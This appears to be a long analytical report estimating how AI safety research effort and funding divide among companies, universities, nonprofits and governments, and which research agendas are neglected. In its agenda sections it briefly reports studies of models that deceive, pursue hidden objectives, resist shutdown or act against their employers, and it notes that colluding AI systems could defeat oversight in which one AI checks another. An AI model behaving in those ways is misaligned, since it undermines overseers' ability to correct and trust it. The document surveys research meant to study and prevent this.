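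A narrower definition makes current giving look much smaller. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a baseline of $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025, while the funders listed above and a few smaller ones gave about $554 million under a looser definition. PierreChuzeville's model projects $410 million for 2027 and $6.84 billion for 2028. Almost all of that increase depends on the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders being able to turn their shares into cash in the same year.

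PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast, and it should stay out of any estimate of present effort. In the model, the field could responsibly use only $920 million of the $6.84 billion in 2028, because there would not yet be enough people and organisations to spend the rest well. If giving grows nearly as fast as the model assumes, the gap between what donors provide and what researchers spend will become a much larger source of error than it is now.

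### Crediting the funder or the researchers

A tally of grants shows who paid for research, not who did it. Most money from philanthropies and research councils goes to people in other organisations, so ranking the sectors by how much they fund can give the opposite order to ranking them by how much research they do. Three of the awards already mentioned show this.

| Award | Who paid | Who received it |
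|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019, $55 million | Nonprofit | University |
| National Science Foundation programme, $20 million | Government $15 million, nonprofit $5 million | Open to universities and nonprofits |
| General support for OpenAI, 2017, $30 million | Nonprofit | OpenAI, then a nonprofit |

When the $105 million is sorted by who paid it, nonprofits account for $90 million, governments for $15 million and universities for none. When it is sorted by who received it, universities account for between $55 million and $75 million, depending on who won the National Science Foundation's grants, and governments for none. OpenAI's $30 million counts under nonprofits because OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017. Sorting recipients by their present form would probably put it under companies.

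A government institute can both fund research and do its own. The UK's AI Security Institute employs technical staff, and in March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for outside researchers. If the £5 million came from the institute's £66 million budget, an estimate based on who does the research should count it under the grant recipients' sectors. That leaves £61 million for the institute, from which its policy and administrative costs should still be subtracted.

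An estimate of how research effort splits should assign money to the organisation that does the research rather than the one that funds it. National R&D surveys mostly work this way, and it makes the money comparable with counts of papers and staff, which are also based on who does the research. It also avoids most double counting, because each organisation reports what it spent on its own research, however many funders the money passed through.

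The genealogy dataset doesn't provide this split, because it records recipients only in free-text descriptions. It has 79 entries, so someone could assign the named recipients to sectors by hand in a day or two. The yearly totals and programme budgets would take longer, because someone would first have to break each one down into the grants and salaries it paid for.

Who pays still matters for judging whether research is independent. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project may end up at universities, and an estimate by performer would count it as university research without showing the company's involvement. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a nonprofit, but its wealth depends on the value of a company whose products its grantees may study. A table with payers in the rows and performers in the columns shows both who paid and who did the research, and counts each payment only once.

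## Combining the counts into one estimate by sector

The table below combines the earlier figures into one estimate for 2025, or for the nearest period with data. Papers and citations are shares of the world total. People are FTEs in technical safety research. Money is what each sector pays per year, whoever does the research. A dagger marks a value that depends on an assumption explained below.

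| Sector | Papers | Citations | People | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3% to 22%† | 11%† to 60%† | 163 to 326† | $106 million† to $1.04 billion† |
| Universities | 51%† to 94%† | 31%† to 87%† | 136 to 3,373† | Not known |
| Nonprofits | 2% to 22%† | Not known | 171† to 381† | $220 million to $554 million |
| Governments | 1% to 5%† | 2%† to 9%† | 51 to 151 | $69 million† to $133 million† |

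No published study appears to divide safety research among all four sectors, so the whole table can't be compared with another estimate. *What holds AI safety together?* sorts institutions by type, but it maps who works with whom and gives no percentages by sector.

### Papers and citations

The low value for companies' share of papers, 3 percent, comes from the ten most active companies in ETO's worldwide count. The high value, 22 percent, is the five companies' share of author credit in the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues collected. Nearly half of the institutions in that study are companies, so 22 percent is the assumed upper limit for companies' share of all safety papers.

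The conference count falls between the two. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on up to 232 of the roughly 2,283 safety papers whose text the researchers could search, or about 10 percent.

For nonprofits, the low value is the 48 conference papers that MATS led, about 2 percent. The high value starts from the roughly 600 papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* links to a safety organisation or funder. Removing the 42 led by Google DeepMind and the 46 led by Mila leaves about 512, or 22 percent. The true share is probably much lower, because these include papers led by other companies and university papers that only acknowledge a funder.

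The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone accounts for about 1 percent of ETO's articles. For governments to reach 5 percent, about seven more government bodies would each have to publish as much as Microsoft, which is tenth on ETO's list. The universities' share is the remainder, which ranges from 100 − 22 − 22 − 5 = 51 percent to 100 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 94 percent, so they have the largest share of papers even when every other sector is at its maximum.

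Multiplying ETO's average number of citations per article for each organisation by its number of articles gives its total citations. Google's 363 articles have about 72,000 citations, more than the 58,000 for Carnegie Mellon's 646. The ten companies together have about 173,000 citations, and Google and Microsoft account for 61 percent of them.

In its previous edition, ETO put the world average at 28 citations per safety article. If that average still holds, the world's roughly 56,000 safety articles have about 1.57 million citations, and the ten companies have 11 percent of them. The high value of 60 percent, from Strauss and colleagues, covers all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, and leaves out authors at other institutions.

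The Chinese Academy of Sciences has about 25,000 citations, or 2 percent. The 9 percent is based on the assumptions that governments write 5 percent of the papers and that all government bodies are cited as often as the academy. Universities again get the remainder, which this time includes the nonprofits' unknown share.

### People and money

Except for nonprofits, the low values for people are the technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese's list of safety organisations. The low value for nonprofits, 171, leaves out the 83 FTEs at training programmes because they are assumed to belong to other sectors. The high values for companies and nonprofits are based on the assumption that the list omits as many company staff as it includes, and half as many nonprofit staff as it includes.

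The company range fits the only other recent estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on safety at generative AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred people.

The high value for governments is the sum of about 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 in the EU's AI safety unit, 10 at the American centre and one at ARIA.

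The high value for universities is the most speculative number in the table. In 2026, 150 of the 954 searchable conference papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Suppose McAleese's 604 FTEs produced those 150 papers, and that the other papers took as much work each. The whole field would then be:

604 × 954 / 150 = about 3,841 FTEs

The total of 3,841 is 3,237 more than McAleese's count of 604 FTEs. Placing all the additional people at universities gives 136 + 3,237 = 3,373 there. This is probably too high, because some of them work at companies that aren't on the list. Staff at safety organisations also do a lot of work that never becomes a conference paper, so the 150 papers took fewer than 604 FTEs. Still, the total is consistent with 80,000 Hours' estimate of "a few thousand" people.

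The company figure is the earlier estimate based on headcount, pay and computing. The two government figures are the dataset's programme budgets converted to yearly amounts, one including work that probably isn't research and one excluding it. For nonprofits, $220 million is PierreChuzeville's figure for "strict" AI safety in 2025, and $554 million is the total that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives for major funders that year. Universities' spending from their own funds is unknown.

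Funding totals also depend on what the compiler includes. *Announcing Trace* describes a database that tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, nearly four times the $763.6 million of itemised grants in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Trace covers over 4,500 grants, compared with 79 in *A Genealogy*, and includes rough estimates where funders haven't published an amount.

Trace also lists more than 1,800 recipients. Someone could sort them to work out which sectors received the money, which the table above doesn't show. This would take about 35 hours at the speed that Yamauchi and Katsurai's team checked institutions by hand.

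### Why the columns should stay separate

Averaging the four columns into a single share for each sector would give an arbitrary result, if only because some cells are blank. Universities have 72.5 percent of the papers and 59 percent of the citations, using the midpoints of the ranges, and 23 percent of the people on McAleese's list. Their share of the money is unknown, so their average is 52 percent if money is left out and 39 percent if it counts as zero.

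An average would also count some evidence twice. The money figure for companies is based on their headcount, so an error in the headcount would affect both columns.

The rows cover different organisations from one column to the next. Of ETO's ten most active companies, only Google and Meta have an entry on McAleese's list. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon add to the company paper count but not the staff count, while Anthropic and OpenAI supply a third of the company FTEs but aren't in ETO's top ten. In the government row, the papers come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while most of the staff are in London.

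People who change jobs cause a further mismatch, because their old papers are still counted under their previous employer. In *What holds AI safety together?*, fewer than 10 percent of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the best-connected quarter. Most of them had moved mid-career. A professor who joined Anthropic in 2024 would count as a company employee in 2025, but most of their papers would still be in the university row.

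### Checking cost per person

Dividing a sector's funding by its headcount should give a believable cost per researcher. For example, a nonprofit researcher paid $150,000 a year costs about $300,000 a year if overheads are as large as the salary.

For companies, the check gives $650,000 to $3.2 million per person. These are the costs assumed in the earlier estimate, so the check can't reveal a mistake in the company row.

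The cost per researcher at nonprofits looks much too high. Dividing $220 million to $554 million by the 254 technical FTEs on McAleese's list gives about $870,000 to $2.2 million each, partly because philanthropies also pay for policy and advocacy. Including the 316 non-technical FTEs at nonprofits lowers the range to about $390,000 to $970,000. The lower figure is believable. The upper figure is still too high, probably because much of the money goes to universities, students and individuals, or to work that recipients will do in later years.

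The government row has the clearest error. McAleese lists one person at ARIA, but ARIA's programme costs about $18 million a year and pays people at other organisations to do the work.

The programmes run by ARIA, the US National Science Foundation and DARPA account for $38 million of the $133 million. Counting the money where the research happens would move at least that much out of the government row, mostly to universities and companies.

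The UK's AI Security Institute does much of its own research, and its £66 million budget for 2025/26 comes to about £660,000 for each of its roughly 100 technical staff. That is high for salary and overheads alone, but the budget also covers policy staff, computing and some outside grants.

### Checking papers per person

The second check needs the number of papers published each year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes a search of arXiv for safety phrases that counts each paper once. It found 351 papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The next table multiplies the 2025 total by each sector's share of papers and divides the result by the technical FTEs on McAleese's list.

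| Sector | Papers in 2025 | People listed | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 114 to 839 | 163 | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| Universities | 1,945 to 3,584 | 136 | 14 to 26 |
| Nonprofits | 76 to 839 | 254 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Governments | 38 to 191 | 51 | 0.7 to 3.7 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's index lists 38 safety publications in 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. McAleese's list has 85 FTEs across the three companies, which works out to a little under half a publication per FTE.

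Nobody writes 14 or 26 papers a year alone, so the university headcount must be far too low. A poor keyword search can't explain these figures, because even if half of the 3,813 papers weren't about safety, the lowest figure for universities would still be seven papers per person.

The check also gives a rough minimum for the number of academics. If each university FTE produced the equivalent of two whole papers a year, more than four times the rate at the three companies, 1,945 papers would take about 970 FTEs. At one paper a year, they would take 1,945 FTEs. Both figures are well above McAleese's 136 and well below the 3,373 in the main table.

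The high values for companies and nonprofits also look doubtful. Five papers per person at companies would be about eleven times the rate at the three leading companies. The figure is probably too high both because companies write much less than 22 percent of the papers and because many of the authors work at companies, such as Microsoft and IBM, that McAleese left out.

### Which assumption matters most

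The next table shows which sector's share moves most when one assumption is changed at a time. The shares of people start from McAleese's list. The shares of money start from $306 million for companies, $220 million for nonprofits and $133 million for governments, and leave out universities because their spending is unknown.

| Assumption | Change | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Academics missing from the headcount | None to 3,237 FTEs | Universities' share of people rises from 23% to 88% |
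| Computing per company researcher | $200,000 to $2 million | Companies' share of money rises from 40% to 66% |
| Definition used for philanthropic money | Strict to loose | Nonprofits' share of money rises from 33% to 56% |
| Government money | Yearly amounts to announced totals | Governments' share of money rises from 20% to 39% |
| Definition used for people | Technical work only to all safety work | Nonprofits' share of people rises from 42% to 52% |

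The number of missing academics affects the split most, by a wide margin. Adding only 118 university FTEs would bring universities level with nonprofits. With the minimum of about 970 from the second check, universities would have 67 percent of the people, nonprofits 18 percent, companies 11 percent and governments 4 percent. This split is more believable than the one from McAleese's list alone, although the number of academics is still very uncertain.

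The second assumption that affects the ranking is how much companies spend on computing per researcher. Companies are the largest of the three payers at $2 million per researcher, and slightly ahead of nonprofits at $200,000. But under the loose definition of philanthropic money, nonprofits lead unless company computing costs are close to $2 million. Any ranking of the payers therefore has to consider both assumptions together.

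Using announced totals for governments is simply a mistake, unlike the other changes, and it puts governments ahead of both companies and nonprofits.

It is harder to test how the definition affects companies' share of papers. That share is about 3 percent in ETO's broad count and 10 percent in the narrower conference count, but the two counts also cover different venues and companies. Delaney and colleagues found 80 company papers under a narrow definition, while Strauss and colleagues found 383 under a broad one. However, Delaney and colleagues didn't count university papers, so we can't tell from their count whether a narrower definition would raise or lower companies' share.

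### Questions to ask about an estimate

Readers can check someone else's estimate for the same errors:

- Does the money belong to the organisation that paid or the one that did the research? ARIA's $18 million for one listed person comes from mixing the two.
- How did the researchers look for academics? A list of safety organisations left universities with at least 14 papers per person.
- Did they calculate one column from another? The cost per person at companies looks reasonable only because it was an input.
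- Do the papers and people in each row come from the same organisations? IBM is in one company column and Anthropic in another.
- Does the money cover the same work as the headcount? Philanthropic grants for policy made technical researchers at nonprofits look far too expensive.
- Are all the amounts for one year? Announced totals nearly doubled governments' share of the money.
- What happened to the blanks? Treating universities' unknown spending as zero cut their average share by 13 percentage points.

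## Judging which research agendas are neglected

Funders need to know which agendas get too little work, as well as which sectors do the research. An agenda is neglected if it gets less effort than its importance and prospects warrant. A low count alone can't show this, because agendas needn't be the same size and counts miss some kinds of work much more than others.

### What three companies published

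Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then considered whether each company's reasons for doing each kind of research were likely to change. The last column of the table gives their forecast.

| Agenda | Papers | Share | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stay high |
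| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stay high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stay high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stay high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Rise somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Rise somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stay low |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Rise somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Stay low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stay low |
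| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Rise somewhat |

Their keyword search of arXiv titles included only papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The first version left out some relevant papers because of a mistake in the code. They finished the corrected version, which the table uses, on 25 September 2024. They seem to have missed one passage in the revision, which still attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although the new total is 19.

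Small errors can greatly change the rankings at the bottom of the table. Three more papers would move multi-agent safety from last place to joint fifth, and the count probably missed some. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, and that the second version's title contained none of their search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research.

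The forecast is based on three incentives for companies to do the research: improving their reputation, dealing with regulation, and making their products more useful. Training from human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Interpretability is less visible to customers, but it attracts skilled staff and could help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions.

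All three incentives looked weak or negative for model organisms. News that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public. The results could encourage new regulation, and a company that had documented a danger might be easier to sue for negligence. The experiments also use simpler models, so a company learns little from them about improving its best ones. One reader objected that the experiments could instead help a company argue against regulation, since one that tried and failed to produce a misaligned model would have evidence that strict rules were unnecessary.

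Multi-agent failures are hard to blame on any one developer, so developers face less pressure from customers and regulators to prevent them. Safety by design is the attempt to build AI that is safe by construction, for example with mathematical proofs about its behaviour. This would probably mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and would take years to produce results.

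The forecast for control is harder to follow. Control research assumes that a model may be working against its developers and looks for ways to prevent harm anyway, such as having a weaker, trusted model check the untrusted model's code. Delaney and colleagues found little reputational benefit in this and knew of no relevant regulation. But they saw no particular obstacle either, so they expected companies to adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked.

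### How the forecast turned out

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists selected work by agenda and by company, which allows a rough check.

| Agenda | Forecast | Company work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Stay low | Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find; OpenAI studied models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training |
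| Multi-agent safety | Stay low | Google DeepMind researchers wrote about economies of AI agents |
| Safety by design | Stay low | No company papers among the five outputs listed for guaranteed-safe AI |
| Control | Rise | Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams for it |
| Honest AI | Rise | Anthropic tested lie detectors; OpenAI trained models to confess |
| Power-seeking | Rise | Anthropic tested whether models would act against their employers; Google DeepMind studied models that resisted shutdown |
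| Unlearning | Rise | Some work at Anthropic, but much of it elsewhere |

The forecast was wrong about model organisms, mostly because of OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work despite its apparent incentives, because its researchers had pioneered it. Fear of bad publicity evidently didn't stop either company. The forecast was more accurate about safety by design and about three of the four agendas that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow.

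It is less clear whether multi-agent safety is neglected. Arb Research's review lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind, and none is about multi-agent safety. But the review's multi-agent section includes *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, both led by Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind. Someone who read only the company's entry would wrongly conclude that it did no work on the topic.

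This check is loose because Arb Research chose the outputs for a different purpose and used different categories. A proper test would repeat the original search for later years and sort the papers by the original rules.

There is less evidence for 2026. Anthropic continued its interpretability work and in May published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Shah and Farquhar reported that Google DeepMind's oversight group was working mostly on debate. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to prefer methods with quicker and more certain rewards than debate. They deliberately excluded the values of staff and managers from their analysis, and those values may explain both the work on debate and the work on model organisms.

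### Agendas at the main conferences

Companies write only a small part of the literature, so other researchers may be working on an agenda that companies ignore. One reader of the company study suspected that researchers outside the companies had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone over the same period. The conference count includes authors from every sector, with each of its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026 assigned to one of 17 subdomains.

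| Subdomain | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
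| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Several of the counts are low mainly because conference papers leave out much of the research. Policy researchers mostly publish elsewhere, so the count of 26 papers doesn't measure how much policy work is done. Dangerous-capability results often appear in the documents that companies release with a new model. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's are about 60 pages long and contain a large amount of its public safety work.

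The count shows only five papers on model organisms mainly because each paper gets a single label. A team might train a deceptive model and then search its internal workings for signs of deception, and that paper could go under interpretability, scheming or model organisms. Arb Research lists 17 outputs from 2025 on emergent misalignment alone, a topic in which researchers train a model to do one bad thing and study how its behaviour worsens in general. Many of those experiments involve model organisms but aren't labelled that way.

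Control research looks small partly because it is new. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly described its work as control, so most of the eight years covered by the conference count predate the term. Arb Research lists 22 control outputs for 2025, but several are blog posts. Some of the 53 monitoring papers and 199 safeguards papers probably also describe methods that a control researcher would use.

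Agent foundations research tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Its paper count is low partly because much of the work appears on internet forums, and machine-learning conferences tend to favour experiments. It is also low because the agenda has lost people, partly over doubts about its prospects. MIRI, for years one of the main organisations working on it, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time.

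The count of 45 multi-agent papers is harder to interpret. Researchers have studied groups of learning agents for decades, and the field has its own conferences. A paper on how such agents learn to cooperate may be relevant to safety, but the classifier will probably label it general capabilities research unless the abstract mentions a risk.

### Grants by agenda

The genealogy dataset sorts $680 million of its itemised grants by line of work and assigns only $1.04 million of that to interpretability over more than twenty years. Its compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field average.

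The $1.04 million can't be close to what interpretability research costs. At $300,000 per person per year, it would fund one researcher for about three and a half years. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering models, which is only one part of interpretability. At the same rate, that part alone would cost $30 million to $60 million a year.

The dataset's interpretability figure covers only grants whose descriptions single out interpretability. Most of the money it leaves out is labelled as something else or not labelled at all. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability staff, and Goodfire's $50 million is venture capital, which the dataset keeps separate. A grant for a nonprofit's general support, or for a fellowship programme, can also pay for interpretability without mentioning it.

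The figure for evaluations, by contrast, is too high. The dataset assigns $96.7 million to them, but $76 million of that is funding for entire government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU, which also write guidance, enforce rules or fund other research. Without these bodies, the total falls to $20.7 million.

The dataset lists the $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute under field-building, although testing models is one of the institute's main jobs. Moving that money to evaluations would raise their total to about $256 million. The estimate can thus vary twelvefold without any change in the amount of testing. Some grants also seem to be missing. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) mentions $25 million from Open Philanthropy for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, while the dataset has only $1.5 million from that funder under evaluations.

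A better method is to divide general support according to what the recipient's staff work on. If a nonprofit with 20 researchers gets $5 million and eight of them work on interpretability, $2 million counts toward interpretability. This takes a phone call to each large recipient or an afternoon reading its staff page, but it would remove the worst errors from both figures.

### Expert opinion

Counts don't measure importance, so some researchers have surveyed experts. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at nonprofits.

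Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they knew on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

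| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Most ratings on either question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 4 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.4 | 7 |
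| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 | 7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |

Evaluation and monitoring scored highest, and machine-learning theory scored lowest. Some areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability, including several kinds of computer security and methods for finding information that a model contains but doesn't output. The two-year, $10 million test disadvantages long or expensive projects, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

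The exact ranking deserves little weight. The survey collected 546 assessments, an average of about five per area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, the area would have scored 19.8 and come third. Multiplying the averages is also somewhat arbitrary, because nothing on the scale makes "strongly agree" worth exactly 25 percent more than "agree".

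Respondents may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues recruited them largely from people who had written leading papers in each area, and asked them to rate areas they knew. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how many rated their own specialism.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability evaluation is underfunded relative to its importance. The ratings they collected only partly support this, because they didn't ask respondents how much work was already under way. Respondents may have considered current funding when they judged what another $10 million would do, but nobody asked them to state it.

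AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' views on which alignment agendas were promising, and that they didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio takes this as support for neglected approaches, which it works on and funds. But researchers can know each other's opinions and still share the same mistakes, and dissatisfaction with the field as a whole doesn't identify which small agenda deserves to grow.

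Judgements about neglect also depend on which areas are considered. In a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens judged that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. Those areas could not have come top in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, which included only technical research.

### Comparing the counts with staff and ratings

Arb Research's staff estimates help separate agendas with few papers from agendas with few people. They are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and some ranges span a factor of ten.

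| Agenda | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff in 2025 (FTEs) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 39%, including scalable oversight | 20% | Over 500 | Not in top 15 |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% | 100–200 for reverse engineering alone | 17.5 for validating and applying it |
| Capability evaluation | 11%, including other safety evaluations | 2% | Over 100 | 19.1–20.2 for specific dangers |
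| Control | 0% | 0.4% | 5–50 | 17.0 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% | 20–25 | 17.6–18.4 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Within safety by design, 3% | No separate category | 10–100 | Not in top 15 |

Capability evaluation has few conference papers but many staff, so its low paper count is weak evidence of neglect. Multi-agent safety is more likely to be neglected, because it is small by every measure but still gets high ratings.

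The estimate of over 500 people working on human feedback covers what Arb Research calls iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs). It includes companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw model into a usable product. McAleese counted only 604 technical FTEs in the whole field, so most of the people in the human feedback estimate must be missing from his list.

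### What to add to a low count

Extra funding can be especially useful for an agenda with few people because each new researcher makes a larger difference. One more person adds 5 percent to a group of 20 but only 0.5 percent to a group of 200. If progress depends on the percentage increase in effort, the smaller agenda is the better choice unless the larger one is more than ten times as valuable. This is only a rule of thumb, because some agendas need a minimum number of people before they produce anything.

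The rule also assumes that the small agenda can succeed. MIRI's retreat from agent foundations is a reason to doubt that adding people there would help. A funder might still accept a small chance of a large result, and Delaney and colleagues argue that funders often should, especially when a project addresses risks that other approaches miss.

An agenda that companies neglect may not be neglected overall, because another sector may be about to do the work. For example, companies publish almost nothing on safety by design, but Delaney and colleagues note that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds such work. They also suggest that universities are well suited to interpretability research because much of it doesn't require the largest models and it produces publishable papers.

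An agenda can also have many people working on it but too few who are independent. Companies have good reasons to develop safety tests, but they also have reasons to make those tests easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies do. Hiring outside testers solves only part of the problem, since testers who depend on companies for business may also be lenient.

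An agenda can seem to disappear because it has become ordinary practice. Reward modelling is the technique behind training from human feedback. Its last recorded event in the genealogy dataset is from 2017, and no itemised grant is labelled as reward modelling. Yet the dataset's arXiv search found 25 papers on such methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Commercial developers now use these methods routinely and pay for most of the work on them.

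A funder should still ask whether companies' ordinary work covers the whole agenda. Companies will keep improving training with human feedback where it makes chatbots more helpful, but they have less reason to study how it fails when people can no longer judge a model's answers. That narrower question could be neglected even though more than 500 people work on the broader method.

### Testing multi-agent safety

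Multi-agent safety passes the first check because its paper count would stay low even if the conference classifier had missed two out of every three relevant papers. The true number would then be 135, still fewer than the 164 on scalable oversight. Arb Research puts about 10 FTEs on theory for aligning multiple AIs and 10 to 15 on tools. It names many of the same people under both, so a total of 20 to 25 may be too high. Including four related entries, on topics such as aligning AI with institutions, would raise the total to between 40 and 65, again with some overlap.

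The case for the importance of multi-agent research is fairly strong. Seven specialists rated its three main areas between 4.43 and 4.57 out of 5. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between trading programs helped to temporarily wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. They also point out that many safety methods use one AI system to check another. Those methods would fail if the two systems colluded, so multi-agent research also protects work on oversight and control.

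The prospects for multi-agent research are good but less certain. The average tractability ratings were 4.14 for metrics and evaluations, 4.00 for security and 3.86 for safety in multi-agent interactions. O'Brien and colleagues meant to limit their list of the 15 most promising areas to those averaging at least 4 on both questions, so safety in multi-agent interactions should not have qualified. Researchers do have concrete things to work on, including tests for collusion and simulated economies of AI agents.

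Companies will probably do some of the research on interactions between AI agents without outside money, because they want to sell agents that deal reliably with other agents. They have less reason to study harms that arise when several companies' products interact, where no single company would be blamed. Such studies would also require competitors to share access to their systems, which could raise trade secret and competition law problems. A university, nonprofit or government institute could more easily test several companies' agents together.

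Unlike human feedback, the agenda hasn't become part of ordinary practice. The closest existing work is the older research on multi-agent learning, which a funder should search for useful results before paying anyone to repeat them. The funder should also consider the risk that methods for teaching AI systems to cooperate could make it easier for them to collude.

An extra $10 million over two years would pay for about 17 people at $300,000 each per year. Adding 17 people would increase the core multi-agent workforce by roughly two thirds or more, compared with 8 to 17 percent for the workforce that reverse-engineers models. Finding 17 suitable people might be harder than finding the money, so the first grants may need to include training.

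On this evidence, multi-agent safety is probably neglected, and the clearest gap is in testing how different companies' agents behave together. The expert ratings are the weakest part of the case, since they come from seven people who may work on the subject. A funder could check them cheaply by asking researchers from other agendas to rate the same proposals.
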